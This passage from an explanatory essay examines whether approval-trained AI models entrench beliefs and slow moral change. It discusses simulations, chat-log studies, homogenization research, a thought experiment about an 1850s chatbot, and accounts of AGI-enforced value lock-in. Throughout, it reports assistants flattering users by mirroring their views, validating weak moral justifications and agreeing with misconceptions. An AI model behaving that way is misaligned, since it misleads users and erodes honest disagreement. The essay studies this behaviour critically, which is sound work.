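The idea first drew support from laboratory experiments. In 2024 Glickman and Sharot reported that biases can grow stronger as people interact with an AI. The same year Nikhil Sharma and colleagues reported a loss of diversity in opinions in a study of search tools built on language models. To see how a feedback loop can amplify a bias, suppose people label photographs of faces, and 55% of them call one ambiguous face sad. A program trained to match as many labels as possible should call that face sad every time. If some people then defer to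 the program, more than 55% will call the face sad in the next round, and further rounds could bring them close to unanimity.

Qiu and colleagues thought such experiments were too far removed from ordinary use. Some had people sort images into two categories, for example. Qiu and colleagues first ran a simulation in everyday language and then studied real conversations.

### A hundred simulated people

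The simulation has 100 agents, each run on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Their starting opinions come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. In each round, another copy of GPT-4.1-nano, introduced to the agents as an expert, reads all 100 opinions and writes a statement that combines them. It has no source of information other than the agents. The agents then read the statement and rewrite their opinions, trusting the expert as much as their instructions specify.

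The researchers ran this on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether people will remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not stepping down from the US Supreme Court. GPT-4.1 scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with opposite stances from the forum at the two ends. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two camps with an average score of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

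Averaging can't explain that result, because the average of the starting opinions would have stayed near 0.5. The expert may have favoured whichever side was slightly more popular, as in the example of the sad face. But GPT-4.1-nano may also have its own bias about Ginsburg. It played the expert and all 100 agents, so that bias could have shifted the whole group. Opinions also converged at the extremes when the starting opinions were different. If a topic always ended at the same extreme, whichever way the group first leaned, the model's bias would be the likelier cause.

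The scores may also exaggerate how extreme the agents became. One agent that had warned about a shrinking workforce changed sides, but its new position was the fairly moderate claim that population decline, "if well-managed", benefits future generations.

Such agents may not resemble people closely. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three comments per topic from the same Reddit forum, then rated their views again on a five-point scale. The researchers then had six language models imitate each participant, using a profile of that person and the same comments.

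Given a person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction, although their predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. All six failed when they also had to predict the starting view. Their answers also changed more often than people's did, in smaller steps, and their rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to people's.

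GPT-4.1-nano was not among the six. But if it has the same habits, 100 agents that yield a little in almost every round will converge much more readily than 100 people, many of whom would not change their minds. Qiu's agents started from opinions that people had posted, but after the first round each agent was revising text the model had written. Pohl and colleagues call this problem "simulation drift". Their results don't explain why Qiu's agents ended up at the extremes, since the models they tested mostly drifted towards neutral positions.

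The agents also never received new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether their consensus would survive it. The simulation shows convergence, which is only part of lock-in.

### What people asked ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users of a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. The conversations span about a year, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, because most of these probably came from automated programs.

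A language model listed the concepts that each message mentioned or implied, such as "climate change" or "government research". The researchers arranged the resulting concepts, about 5.4 million in total, in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Most of the analysis used only the concepts that the paper calls "value-laden", which are the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

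#### How the score works

The main measure, lineage diversity, takes pairs of concepts from people's messages and asks how much of the tree lies between them. If the tree holds *T* concepts, and the smallest branch containing both members of a pair holds *B*, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*

Take a tree of just 100 concepts:

| Pair of concepts | Smallest shared branch (*B*) | *T*/*B* | Diversity if every pair were like this |
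|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion and import tariffs | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Abortion and euthanasia | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Abortion and abortion | 1 | 100 | 0 |

If half the pairs were like the first row and half like the second, the average ratio would be 5.5 and the diversity 0.63.

Because the formula takes the average before the logarithm, repeated concepts lower the diversity score a lot. If nine pairs in ten are unrelated and the tenth is the same concept twice, the average ratio is 10.9 and the score falls to 0.48. In a tree of five million concepts, the score would fall to about 0.45 if one pair in a thousand repeated a concept and all the others were unrelated. That would happen if a single concept made up about 3% of everything people mentioned. An election or a craze could therefore lower the score noticeably while people's other interests stayed just as varied.

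#### Trends and version changes

The researchers first asked whether diversity fell over the year. Among value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. The GPT-3.5-turbo result depends on the method. A second measure, based on how deep in the tree two concepts meet, fell for the same concepts. Across all concepts, diversity fell when the researchers kept suspected automated messages and rose when they removed them.

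People may have used the two models for different kinds of task, which could change each model's conversations even if nobody's interests changed. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this would explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts, but say the cause needs more analysis.

Their second test uses the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on people's messages, such as the gradual arrival of new users, should change smoothly, so a sharp bend in the trend on a switch date would suggest that the switch caused it. To detect such a bend, a regression kink design fits one curve to the data before the date and another to the data after it, then compares their slopes where they meet. The trend can bend downward without diversity falling, for example if diversity had been rising by 0.01 a month and then levelled off.

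On the main measure, the trend for value-laden concepts bent downwards at all three switches in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers consider the evidence strong for the GPT-4 switch and the first GPT-3.5-turbo switch, but ambiguous for the second GPT-3.5-turbo switch, because several other measures showed no significant bend there and one leaned upwards.

Bends like these could appear if each new version attracted different users. To check, the researchers followed some of the heaviest users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure, and tested whether each person's concepts became less varied as version changes accumulated. They controlled for the date, the user's language, the length of conversations and other differences. The estimated effect was negative in all six versions of the analysis but statistically significant in only two. Both of those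 used measures that the researchers had chosen as secondary because they ignore how closely topics are related. The main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). The six analyses also drew on largely the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

#### What the logs leave open

WildChat provides evidence about the variety of topics people raise, which may or may not follow the variety of their beliefs. Two people who take opposite sides on abortion both mention abortion, so the scores don't distinguish between them. A population that kept discussing as many subjects as before could come to agree about everything, or split into hostile camps, without changing its score.

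Qiu and colleagues also didn't show that new versions had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. They assume that newer versions learned from newer human data, and that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. But a new version could change what people ask just by behaving differently. People might bring it more programming and less politics if it wrote better code, or stop asking about religion if it refused more of those questions. Either could alter the trend on the switch date without any feedback from users to the model.

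Something unrelated could also have happened around the same time, such as the start of a school holiday or a wave of visitors from a popular forum. With only three switch dates, one or two coincidences would matter a lot. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why diversity fell after new versions appeared. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own users, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter chatbots' answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the WildChat analysis on other conversations or published a detailed critique of it.

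### Uniformity in what models write

If chatbots are making people more alike, their answers should be fairly uniform. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from WildChat and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the answers were on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models in the Qwen family produced identical ones.

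High similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high answers with different ideas would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang's study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how much of that excess is specific to machines. Similarity scores also vary with the length of the texts, a problem described in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026).

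Schaeffer's team did confirm that models can be very repetitive. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried, and rewording the request reliably produced more variety.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares short opinion pieces that invited contributors wrote for 195 debates in The New York Times with five models' answers to the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made roughly that case, and the others wrote about topics including hand-washing, advertising,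 religious ritual and the messiness of life.

The human figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary readers, since editors who stage a debate have good reason to invite people who will say different things. The models' arguments also became much more varied when the researchers asked for variety, with between 45% and 82% of them unique, depending on the model. Even then, each model produced only about half of the arguments that the human writers had made.

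Kim's team also tested whether approval could be part of the cause. Two reward models trained on human preferences scored essays with common arguments higher than essays with unusual ones in 66% to 75% of debates. Training an assistant to score well on such a reward model would make common arguments even more common. This is a second way for approval to narrow what people read, and unlike flattery, it works even if the user never states an opinion. Some arguments may be common because they are good. A language model that judged only the quality of the arguments also preferred the common ones, though less strongly.

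### Uniformity in what people write

Most experiments have found that using a language model makes people's work somewhat less varied, even though they can ignore or rewrite what the model gives them. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), writers who used a language model produced less varied essays as a group, and stories that drew on a model's ideas were individually better but more alike. The paper also cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

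The rise of nearly 70% in neutral essays, which supporters and critics of personalised assistants both have reason to cite, comes from a small experiment. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The increase occurred among the 27 heavy users, who had the model write much of their text. Each person wrote only one essay, so the result doesn't show the effect of prolonged exposure to AI. The heavy users also chose to rely on the model, and people with no firm view on the question may have been readier to do so.

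What someone submits may also differ from what they believe, since an essay can move towards a model's position without its author's opinion changing. Heavy users were more likely to say the essay was not in their own voice. The same researchers had three models revise 86 essays students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Even when asked only to correct the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. The corrected version added that this was true only until people could introduce them efficiently and enjoy the advantages.

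Writing with an AI model can also change people's opinions. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a model configured to favour one side of a debate. The model shifted both the arguments they made and the attitudes they reported afterwards. But *Technohybridism* notes that studies of this kind usually cover single sessions or limited samples.

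#### Style without substance

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) argues that researchers have often mistaken similar wording for similar thinking. He tested this on computer code, where the two are easier to separate. He compared 61,565 entries to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026 on Kaggle, a programming contest website with public records of how thousands of people tackled the same problems.

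The contest entries became more alike in their wording, such as the names programmers gave to variables and the way they loaded data. There was no significant change over time in how varied their approaches were. Wording also became more alike among people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so newcomers who relied on AI don't explain the result. Approaches were slightly more similar in contests where more of the code appeared to come from AI, but the difference was about half as large as the one for wording.

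Burtch's explanation is that people keep some choices for themselves and leave the rest to the model. A contestant may specify the method but not the variable names, so the names converge on the model's defaults while the methods stay varied. Contestants also have a strong reason to differ, because copying everyone else's approach won't win. Someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a new tax has no such incentive and may leave the whole judgment to the chatbot.

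### Closer together or further apart

The individual loop should keep people's views apart or push them further apart, while the collective loop should make them more alike. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to an ordinary assistant. This counts against individual entrenchment, at least for the kind of decisions they studied. It is also what the early stages of collective convergence would look like, but it doesn't confirm the collective loop, because no later model learned from the participants' choices.

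Both patterns could occur in the same population. If Burtch's explanation carries over from code to opinions, people will tell an assistant what they think about subjects they care about, and it may repeat those opinions back to them. On subjects they have never considered, they will ask an open question and get much the same answer as everyone else. Opinions on abortion could then diverge while opinions on pension rules converged. Within one debate, two sides could move further apart in their conclusions while the people on each side came to rely on fewer arguments. A single score for the whole population would combine these changes.

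People's views can also converge because they are learning, as the smaller errors in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggest. Researchers could separate learning from deference by comparing questions the assistant gets right with questions it gets wrong. People who weigh its reasons should accept its right answers more readily than its wrong ones. If they accept both equally, their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are true. In tests by Ross and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed on average with several common financial misconceptions, so people who deferred to it would converge on those errors as easily as on facts.

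Burtch's data includes a case of convergence that truth can't explain. Programs that use random numbers often need a starting value, called a seed, and programmers mostly regard the choice as unimportant. Many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about 42% of the Kaggle entries that set a seed used 42, and the share was already rising slowly. By May 2026 it was 91.9%. Entries whose comments looked more like AI writing were also more likely to use 42. Since no evidence favours 42 over 41, a shared source is the obvious explanation for most of the increase. None of the studies of opinions has found a case this clear.

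## Whether approval-trained assistants would halt moral change

It does no harm if nearly every programmer picks 42. Uniform moral opinions could do a lot of harm, because a society that is wrong about a moral question needs some people to disagree and others to listen to them. The argument that assistants trained on approval would deprive it of both has four premises:

1. Some of the moral views that most people hold today are mistaken.
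2. Societies corrected earlier mistakes through dissent, argument and contact with the people they were harming.
3. Training on approval rewards the views people already hold.
4. Heavy reliance on assistants trained this way would weaken dissent, argument and contact.

If all four premises are true, moral change should slow down, and some present mistakes should last longer than they otherwise would. Concluding that moral change would stop for good requires further premises about power and technology.

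### Mistakes in present morality

The case for the first premise is mostly historical. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that every age has held opinions that later ages found false and even absurd, and that many opinions common in his own time would also be rejected. His own book contains an example, since it defends freedom of thought but makes an exception for societies that Mill called barbarous, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it aimed to improve the people. Few of his admirers would defend that passage now. If his British contemporaries had rated a chatbot's answers about colonial rule, they would probably have rewarded answers close to Mill's view.

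History doesn't show which of our present views are wrong, or that the next change will be an improvement. Societies sometimes abandon good values, so anything that slows moral change will protect some of what they have right. Later disapproval is also weak evidence of error, since every age tends to regard the path to its own values as progress. But the premise is only that some present moral views are mistaken. To reject it, someone would have to believe that our generation is the first to get everything right, or that moral views can't be mistaken at all.

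### How societies changed their minds

Mill gave several reasons to value dissent. An unpopular opinion may be true. If it is false, people who never have to answer it forget the grounds for their own view, and eventually forget what the view means. Most often, he thought, each side has part of the truth, and the majority needs the dissenters for the part it lacks. The second reason applies even when the majority is right, so Mill would also have objected to an assistant that protected true beliefs from challenge.

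Mill thought that fairly mild pressure could keep an opinion from spreading. In the England of his day, heretics were no longer killed, but social disapproval led them to hide their views, which survived in small circles without reaching the public. The worry about assistants resembles this more than it resembles censorship, since an opinion could remain legal while chatbots gave most people no reason to consider it.

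The philosopher Philip Kitcher puts more weight on the people who suffer. He describes morality as a social technology that our ancestors invented because human sympathy is limited, according to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*. On his account, societies make moral progress when they change their practices to overcome their problems. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks these changes were slower and less steady than they needed to be, although acceptance of same-sex love came comparatively fast. As a remedy, he proposes conversations that include the perspective of everyone a problem affects, in which people respond to one another's feelings as well as their arguments.

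Kitcher distinguishes two obstacles to progress. In cases of exclusion, oppressed people complain and nobody listens. In cases of false consciousness, they have absorbed their society's judgment of them and don't complain.

Moral change has had causes other than conversation. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti won their freedom by revolt. In 1833 the British Parliament passed a law that abolished slavery in most of the empire and compensated the owners, and the United States ended slavery through a civil war. None of these events depended on persuading the slaveholders. Morals also change as economies change and new generations grow up with different assumptions. Assistants could therefore weaken conversation as a source of moral change and leave the other sources intact.

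Still, laws and armies need supporters, who must first form their convictions. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. If he is right, a movement may be most fragile when it has very few members, and a slight obstacle then could matter more than a large one later.

### What approval training rewards

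Technology could entrench values long before chatbots existed. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) cites the planner Robert Moses's low bridges in New York, which limited public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to wealthier areas, and Baron Haussmann's wide Paris boulevards, which made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. The paper argues that no technology used on a large scale is neutral, because it always makes some outcomes more likely than others. By this reasoning, even an assistant that refused to discuss slavery would have an effect, since it would leave existing customs unchallenged.

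To guard against moral error, Gabriel and Ghazavi want designers to look beyond their own beliefs to a vision of the good life that has wide support and takes account of what different communities need. They also stress consulting the people a technology significantly affects. In a slave-holding society, these aims would conflict, because the enslaved would reject the vision that most free citizens endorsed. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise this difficulty in a footnote, asking what designers should do when a whole society is in error. They refer to Allen Buchanan's work on "social moral epistemology", the study of which institutions and practices make systematic moral error less likely.

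The third premise is only partly true of approval training. A rater can like an answer for its reasoning without sharing its moral view. In the preference data Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that validated users' poor moral justifications, but the raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured answers that didn't. Raters may also adopt new moral views sooner than the public does. If a company hired mostly young people from large cities as raters, its assistant might spread a minority's values and speed up moral change.

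But approval can favour familiar moral arguments even when nobody is looking for flattery. In most debates, the reward models that Kim and colleagues tested scored essays with common arguments higher than essays with unusual ones. A new moral argument is unusual by definition, so this kind of reward would work against it even if it was good.

### An assistant in a slave-holding society

Suppose South Carolina had a chatbot in the 1850s. It learned from newspapers, sermons and court reports, and its developer trained it to give the answers most raters preferred. All the raters were free white citizens. In the 1860 census, 57% of the state's people were enslaved, so most of the population may well have hated slavery, but state law prohibited anyone from teaching enslaved people to read. Mill had described the same problem in politics, where "the will of the people" can mean the will of whoever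 manages to pass for the majority.

Including enslaved people among the raters would correct Kitcher's problem of exclusion only if they could answer safely, and most would have had good reason to fear punishment. It would do little about false consciousness, because anyone who had accepted the sermons defending slavery would reward the chatbot for repeating them.

Three people consult the chatbot. A planter writes that his slaves live better than English factory workers. An abolitionist writes that nobody can rightfully own another person. A young man with an inheritance asks whether he should buy a slave, and gives no opinion. The answers they get depend on whether the chatbot mirrors each user's views or repeats the average view of its raters.

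| Who asks | Individual mirroring | Collective averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Planter | Agrees, and adds arguments from scripture and economics | Agrees, because most raters do |
| Abolitionist | Agrees, and helps to draft a pamphlet | Politely disagrees, and suggests campaigning for kinder masters |
| Young man | Follows any hint of a leaning, or else gives the usual answer | Gives the usual answer, with advice on a master's duties |

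The planter gets much the same reply from either system, so he couldn't tell from his own conversations which one he was using.

The averaged reply to the young man might condemn cruelty, recommend decent food and housing, and note that some people have religious doubts. It need not sound like propaganda, and it would seem moderate because it lay in the middle of the raters' opinions. But nearly all of those opinions took ownership itself for granted, so the reply would too.

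Mirroring seems fairer, and it would help the abolitionist. A lone dissenter could get encouragement, arguments and feedback on a pamphlet that the neighbours would have burned. Some people who would otherwise have kept quiet might speak out. If the chatbot helped every isolated critic in the state this way, it could do more for dissent than any newspaper.

However, equal support for both sides favours the existing law. The planter already has the law on his side and doesn't need to convert anyone, but the abolitionist does, and the same chatbot makes this harder by assuring slaveholders that they are right.

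Mirroring can also turn a leaning into certainty. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a naive user who is 77% confident in a claim and receives only sycophantic replies ends up certain of it about 97% of the time. If the young man's upbringing had left him 77% sure that slavery was acceptable, and he let this show, a mirroring chatbot could make him certain of it. The model concerns a factual question, so applying it here assumes that people treat agreement on moral questions as evidence much as they do on factual ones.

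#### Slower change and stalled change

A simple example shows why the difference between mirroring and averaging matters. Suppose that 5% of free citizens oppose slavery, and that each defender's chance of changing sides in a given year is one tenth of the opponents' share, so it starts at 0.5% and rises as the movement grows. Without a chatbot, opponents make up half of the citizens after about 29 years. If mirroring makes defenders half as easy to persuade, this takes about 59 years.

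An averaging chatbot also wins some opponents back to the majority view. The outcome depends on how many.

| Opponents the chatbot wins back each year | Time until opponents are half the citizens |
|---|---|
| None | 29 years |
| 2% | 40 years |
| 4% | 67 years |
| 6% | Never (the movement stalls at 40%) |
| 10% | Never (the movement dies out) |

The movement stops short of a majority if the chatbot wins back 5% or more each year. If it wins back less, opponents eventually become the majority, and the averaging chatbot adopts their view. If its developer retrains it promptly, it then pushes the remaining defenders towards abolition. The same system can therefore delay a moral change for decades and then speed it up.

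The movement stalled at 40% could still grow. If a war or a popular novel made people 50% more persuadable, the movement would reach half of the citizens in about ten years. All these rates are invented, and the example leaves out every cause of abolition except persuasion.

### Whether reliance would weaken dissent

The thought experiment's fourth premise is that people take moral guidance from the chatbot. Experiments so far support it only in part. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a quarrel with an approving chatbot were less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot disapproved. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary assistants brought opposing choices closer together, and that participants were less keen to consult an assistant about moral questions than about other tasks. These experiments were single sessions with people who had grown up without chatbots,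 so they don't show how someone who had relied on one since childhood would judge right and wrong.

The effect also depends on whom the chatbot replaces. Users lose little if they would otherwise have asked a friend who also always takes their side. But if they would have gone to the person they had wronged, they lose the contact that Kitcher considers essential, and their moral outlook could narrow as a result.

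#### Unfamiliar arguments

Assistants can also bring people moral arguments they would never otherwise have met. In 1835 a mob in Charleston, South Carolina, burned abolitionist pamphlets that had arrived by post. A chatbot that was trained on those pamphlets and explained them privately to anyone who asked could have seriously threatened slavery. Today's language models are trained on text from many countries and centuries, so they can present the case against a local custom to someone whose whole village supports it. That person can ask follow-up questions at any hour without the neighbours hearing about it from the model.

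However, the user usually has to ask. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the models' arguments were far less varied than human writers' until the researchers requested variety. A person who has never suspected that a custom might be wrong won't ask for the case against it. If users give lower ratings to an assistant that challenges them, approval training also gives developers little reason to make the assistant volunteer that case.

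Mill thought people needed to hear opposing arguments from someone who believed them and defended them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who present them along with their refutations. A chatbot's summary of the case against slavery would fail this test and be a poor substitute for meeting someone who had escaped slavery.

But Mill also saw that as more truths became settled, fewer people would be left to challenge them. He regretted the loss of Socratic dialogue, which had forced people to see how little they understood their own opinions, and wanted teachers to invent a replacement. An assistant could do this job well if its developer accepted some lower ratings. It could argue against a user's view for as long as the user wanted, even on subjects where no human opponent was available.

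Kitcher, too, thinks technology can help with the conversations he has in mind. His interviewer, Julia Hermann, wondered whether people respond to one another as sympathetically through a screen as they do face to face. Her question is harder to answer for chatbots, because there is nobody on the other side for the user to sympathise with.

### Retraining as values change

Developers can retrain an assistant within months, whereas New York would have to rebuild Robert Moses's bridges to undo their effect. If people's values change, so will their ratings, and later models can learn the new values. This is a good reason to expect that approval training alone won't preserve one generation's morality indefinitely.

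In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) accept that assistants should keep up with changing values, but argue that merely following the changes still tends to reinforce the status quo. They want training methods that learn how moral progress happens, an aim they call progress alignment. To test such methods, they built an experimental environment from nine centuries of writing.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents and other text from 1221 to 2022. For each century, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, an open language model, on text from that century. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past. To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldview, then condensed the answers into 19 scores. They considered two models close if their scores had a similar pattern.

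In each of the three tasks, an assistant moves through the centuries in order and learns from the preferences of each century's model:

- In the Follow task, the assistant scores well if its values match those of the current century.
- In Predict, it scores well if its values resemble those of later centuries.
- In Coevolve, its answers also retrain the stand-in for the population. The score depends on how close the population's values come to those of later centuries.

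Coevolve is a small version of the collective loop. Qiu and colleagues compared followers, assistants that learned each century's preferences, with forecasters, which learned a forecast made by extending recent trends in those preferences. Under a training method that needs no reward model, the most elaborate forecaster scored 38.96 on Coevolve and the follower scored 36.65. But the follower trained with RLHF scored 38.65, almost as high as that forecaster. On Predict, the best follower scored higher than every forecaster, although forecasting was meant to improve prediction.

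The researchers call these results exploratory. The comparison also leaves out the two cases that would test the lock-in argument most directly: an assistant frozen at one century's values and a population with no assistant. Without them, the scores can't show whether following slowed the population's moral change or by how much.

The stand-ins are another weak point. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the texts have little cultural diversity. Llama 3 was also trained on modern writing before any medieval text, so the "13th-century" model probably still reflected many modern assumptions.

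The scoring also raises a philosophical problem, because a forecast of moral change is a useful guide to moral progress only if the change is for the better. The researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but Predict and Coevolve reward matching the values of later centuries, whatever those values were. An assistant in the 15th century could have gained credit for anticipating the racial theories that later Europeans used to justify the Atlantic slave trade.

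The team opened the tasks to outside researchers through a public leaderboard. Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later co-led the 2025 work on the lock-in hypothesis, which studies whether the feedback loop exists. In that work, Qiu and colleagues describe the error of treating people's feedback as independent of the AI. The same error limits what retraining can do. If the previous assistant discouraged people from changing their minds, their new ratings will look much like the old ones, and the developer will see no change to follow.

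### Telling lock-in from justified agreement

A persistent moral consensus is not by itself a sign of lock-in. Nearly everyone now rejects slavery, and an assistant that helped keep it that way would be doing some good. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and welcomed this where the doctrines were true. But if critics could identify lock-in only by deciding which values are right, they would be asking everyone else to trust their judgment instead of the assistant's.

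One way to judge a consensus is by how it survives. Mill held that we may rely on an opinion only if everyone is free to contradict it and try to disprove it. The modern rejection of slavery meets this standard, because anybody can read the old defences of slavery and see how badly they fail. South Carolina's support for slavery in the 1850s did not meet it, because slavery's defenders burned opposing pamphlets and punished the people with most reason to object.

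Researchers could apply a version of this test to assistants by randomly assigning some users to hear the best case against a common moral view, from people who sincerely reject it, and counting how many change their minds. If many did, their earlier agreement would have depended partly on not hearing strong opposition. A low count would be harder to interpret, since users might have good reasons for their view or might have stopped listening. The test also measures persuasion rather than truth, so a skilled advocate for a terrible cause could make a sound consensus look fragile.

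#### If there are no moral truths

Error theorists hold that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts, and that they all fail because no such facts exist. Gabriel and Ghazavi concede that their advice about guarding against moral error assumes that such error is possible, which error theorists and some other sceptics dispute. For an error theorist, the first premise is false in its usual sense, and a society with locked-in values has not missed out on any moral truth.

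An anti-realist can still object to lock-in. Someone who thinks that values express human attitudes may want those attitudes to remain open to new experience, or may care about the people who suffer under the current ones. Kitcher, for example, rejects the idea that moral progress consists in discovering mind-independent truths, but still counts abolition as progress because it overcame a problem in how people lived together. On his view, a society that can no longer hear about such problems has lost something, even though it has not missed any moral fact.

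Realists have little advantage in practice. Even if slavery is wrong as a matter of fact, no instrument can detect that, so people have to discover it through reflection and argument. Realists and anti-realists could therefore agree that a society needs free discussion that includes the people the society harms, even if they disagree about its purpose.

*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) uses Kitcher's theory as a test case to examine the idea that good moral method might itself be a form of progress, as well as a means to it. If so, people who let an assistant do their moral thinking would lose something even if every answer were right. But if good method is valuable only for its results, they might reasonably leave that thinking to a very reliable assistant.

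A procedure can't be completely neutral between values, though. Kitcher's requires that everyone affected be heard, and a slaveholder would have refused to count enslaved people as participants. Anyone who uses such a procedure to diagnose lock-in makes the moral assumption that such people's complaints matter, which is a much smaller assumption than a full list of correct moral views.

### What a permanent halt would require

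MacAskill compares society today to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies three contentious claims behind this comparison: that society is relatively malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early flexibility to later rigidity. Approval-trained assistants could make values harder to change without fixing them permanently. For values to last indefinitely, something would have to overcome all the forces that have upset every previous moral order.

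MacAskill's account of how values could become permanent relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. In a passage of his book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he imagines AGI systems that never age, copy themselves at will and serve a single ruling ideology with no rivals left to replace it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues on technical grounds that AGI-based institutions could preserve detailed values and competently pursue them for millions of years.

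Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a later essay by MacAskill, explains how this might work. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies of it in many places. The government could also reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

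An approval-trained assistant is almost the opposite of this guardian, which has to keep its values whatever people come to think. Training pulls the assistant towards whatever people currently like, and the assistant has no power to arrest anyone. Lasting control through approval would require what people approve of to stay the same, so something would have to stop the next generation from growing up with different tastes.

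Forethought lists several developments that could halt moral change. People might live indefinitely and hold on to power, or choose the values of their biological and digital descendants. They might alter their own minds to make certain beliefs unshakeable. A global government would remove the pressure of foreign competition, and a world that had already discovered every important technology would no longer be disrupted by new inventions. Forethought doesn't claim that these developments are certain, but considers some of them fairly likely within our lifetimes.

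Permanence also requires the chance of failure to keep shrinking. MacAskill describes a regime that is secure for ten years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure the next 40, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose such a regime has a 10% chance of collapse in every period, however long the period is. It has about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which together last more than 10,000 years, but it is certain to collapse eventually. If the chance of collapse instead starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever, although the two regimes look identical for the first ten years.

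Approval-trained assistants could contribute to permanent lock-in by affecting which values are in place when it begins. If they delayed a moral change by 30 years, and a government installed an AGI to guard its constitution during those years, the AGI would enforce the older values permanently. The assistants could never have caused a permanent halt by themselves.

Approval-trained assistants could also weaken the effect of generational change without new technology for designing minds. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people forming their views without too much pressure from the old, much as Max Planck thought that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them. Children who learn right and wrong partly from an assistant will learn indirectly from the adults whose ratings trained it. That pressure is probably lighter than the pressure from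 parents, schools and churches, which has never stopped children from disagreeing with their elders. But those influences vary between families and towns, while a few popular assistants could teach much the same morals to children all over the world.

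## What reduces the reinforcement of existing beliefs

Developers can weaken the reinforcement by changing what training rewards, and users can weaken it by asking for the case against their own view. Neither step prevents an assistant's influence on people from shaping later training data, so this collective feedback loop needs separate remedies. Most of the available figures concern training, and most of those come from the companies that sell the assistants.

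### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Using raters who don't favour agreement would solve the problem at its source, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that developers will often be unable to find them. The paper instead proposes correcting the reward so that, on prompts where the user's belief is false, training doesn't make the assistant endorse that belief more often than the base model did.

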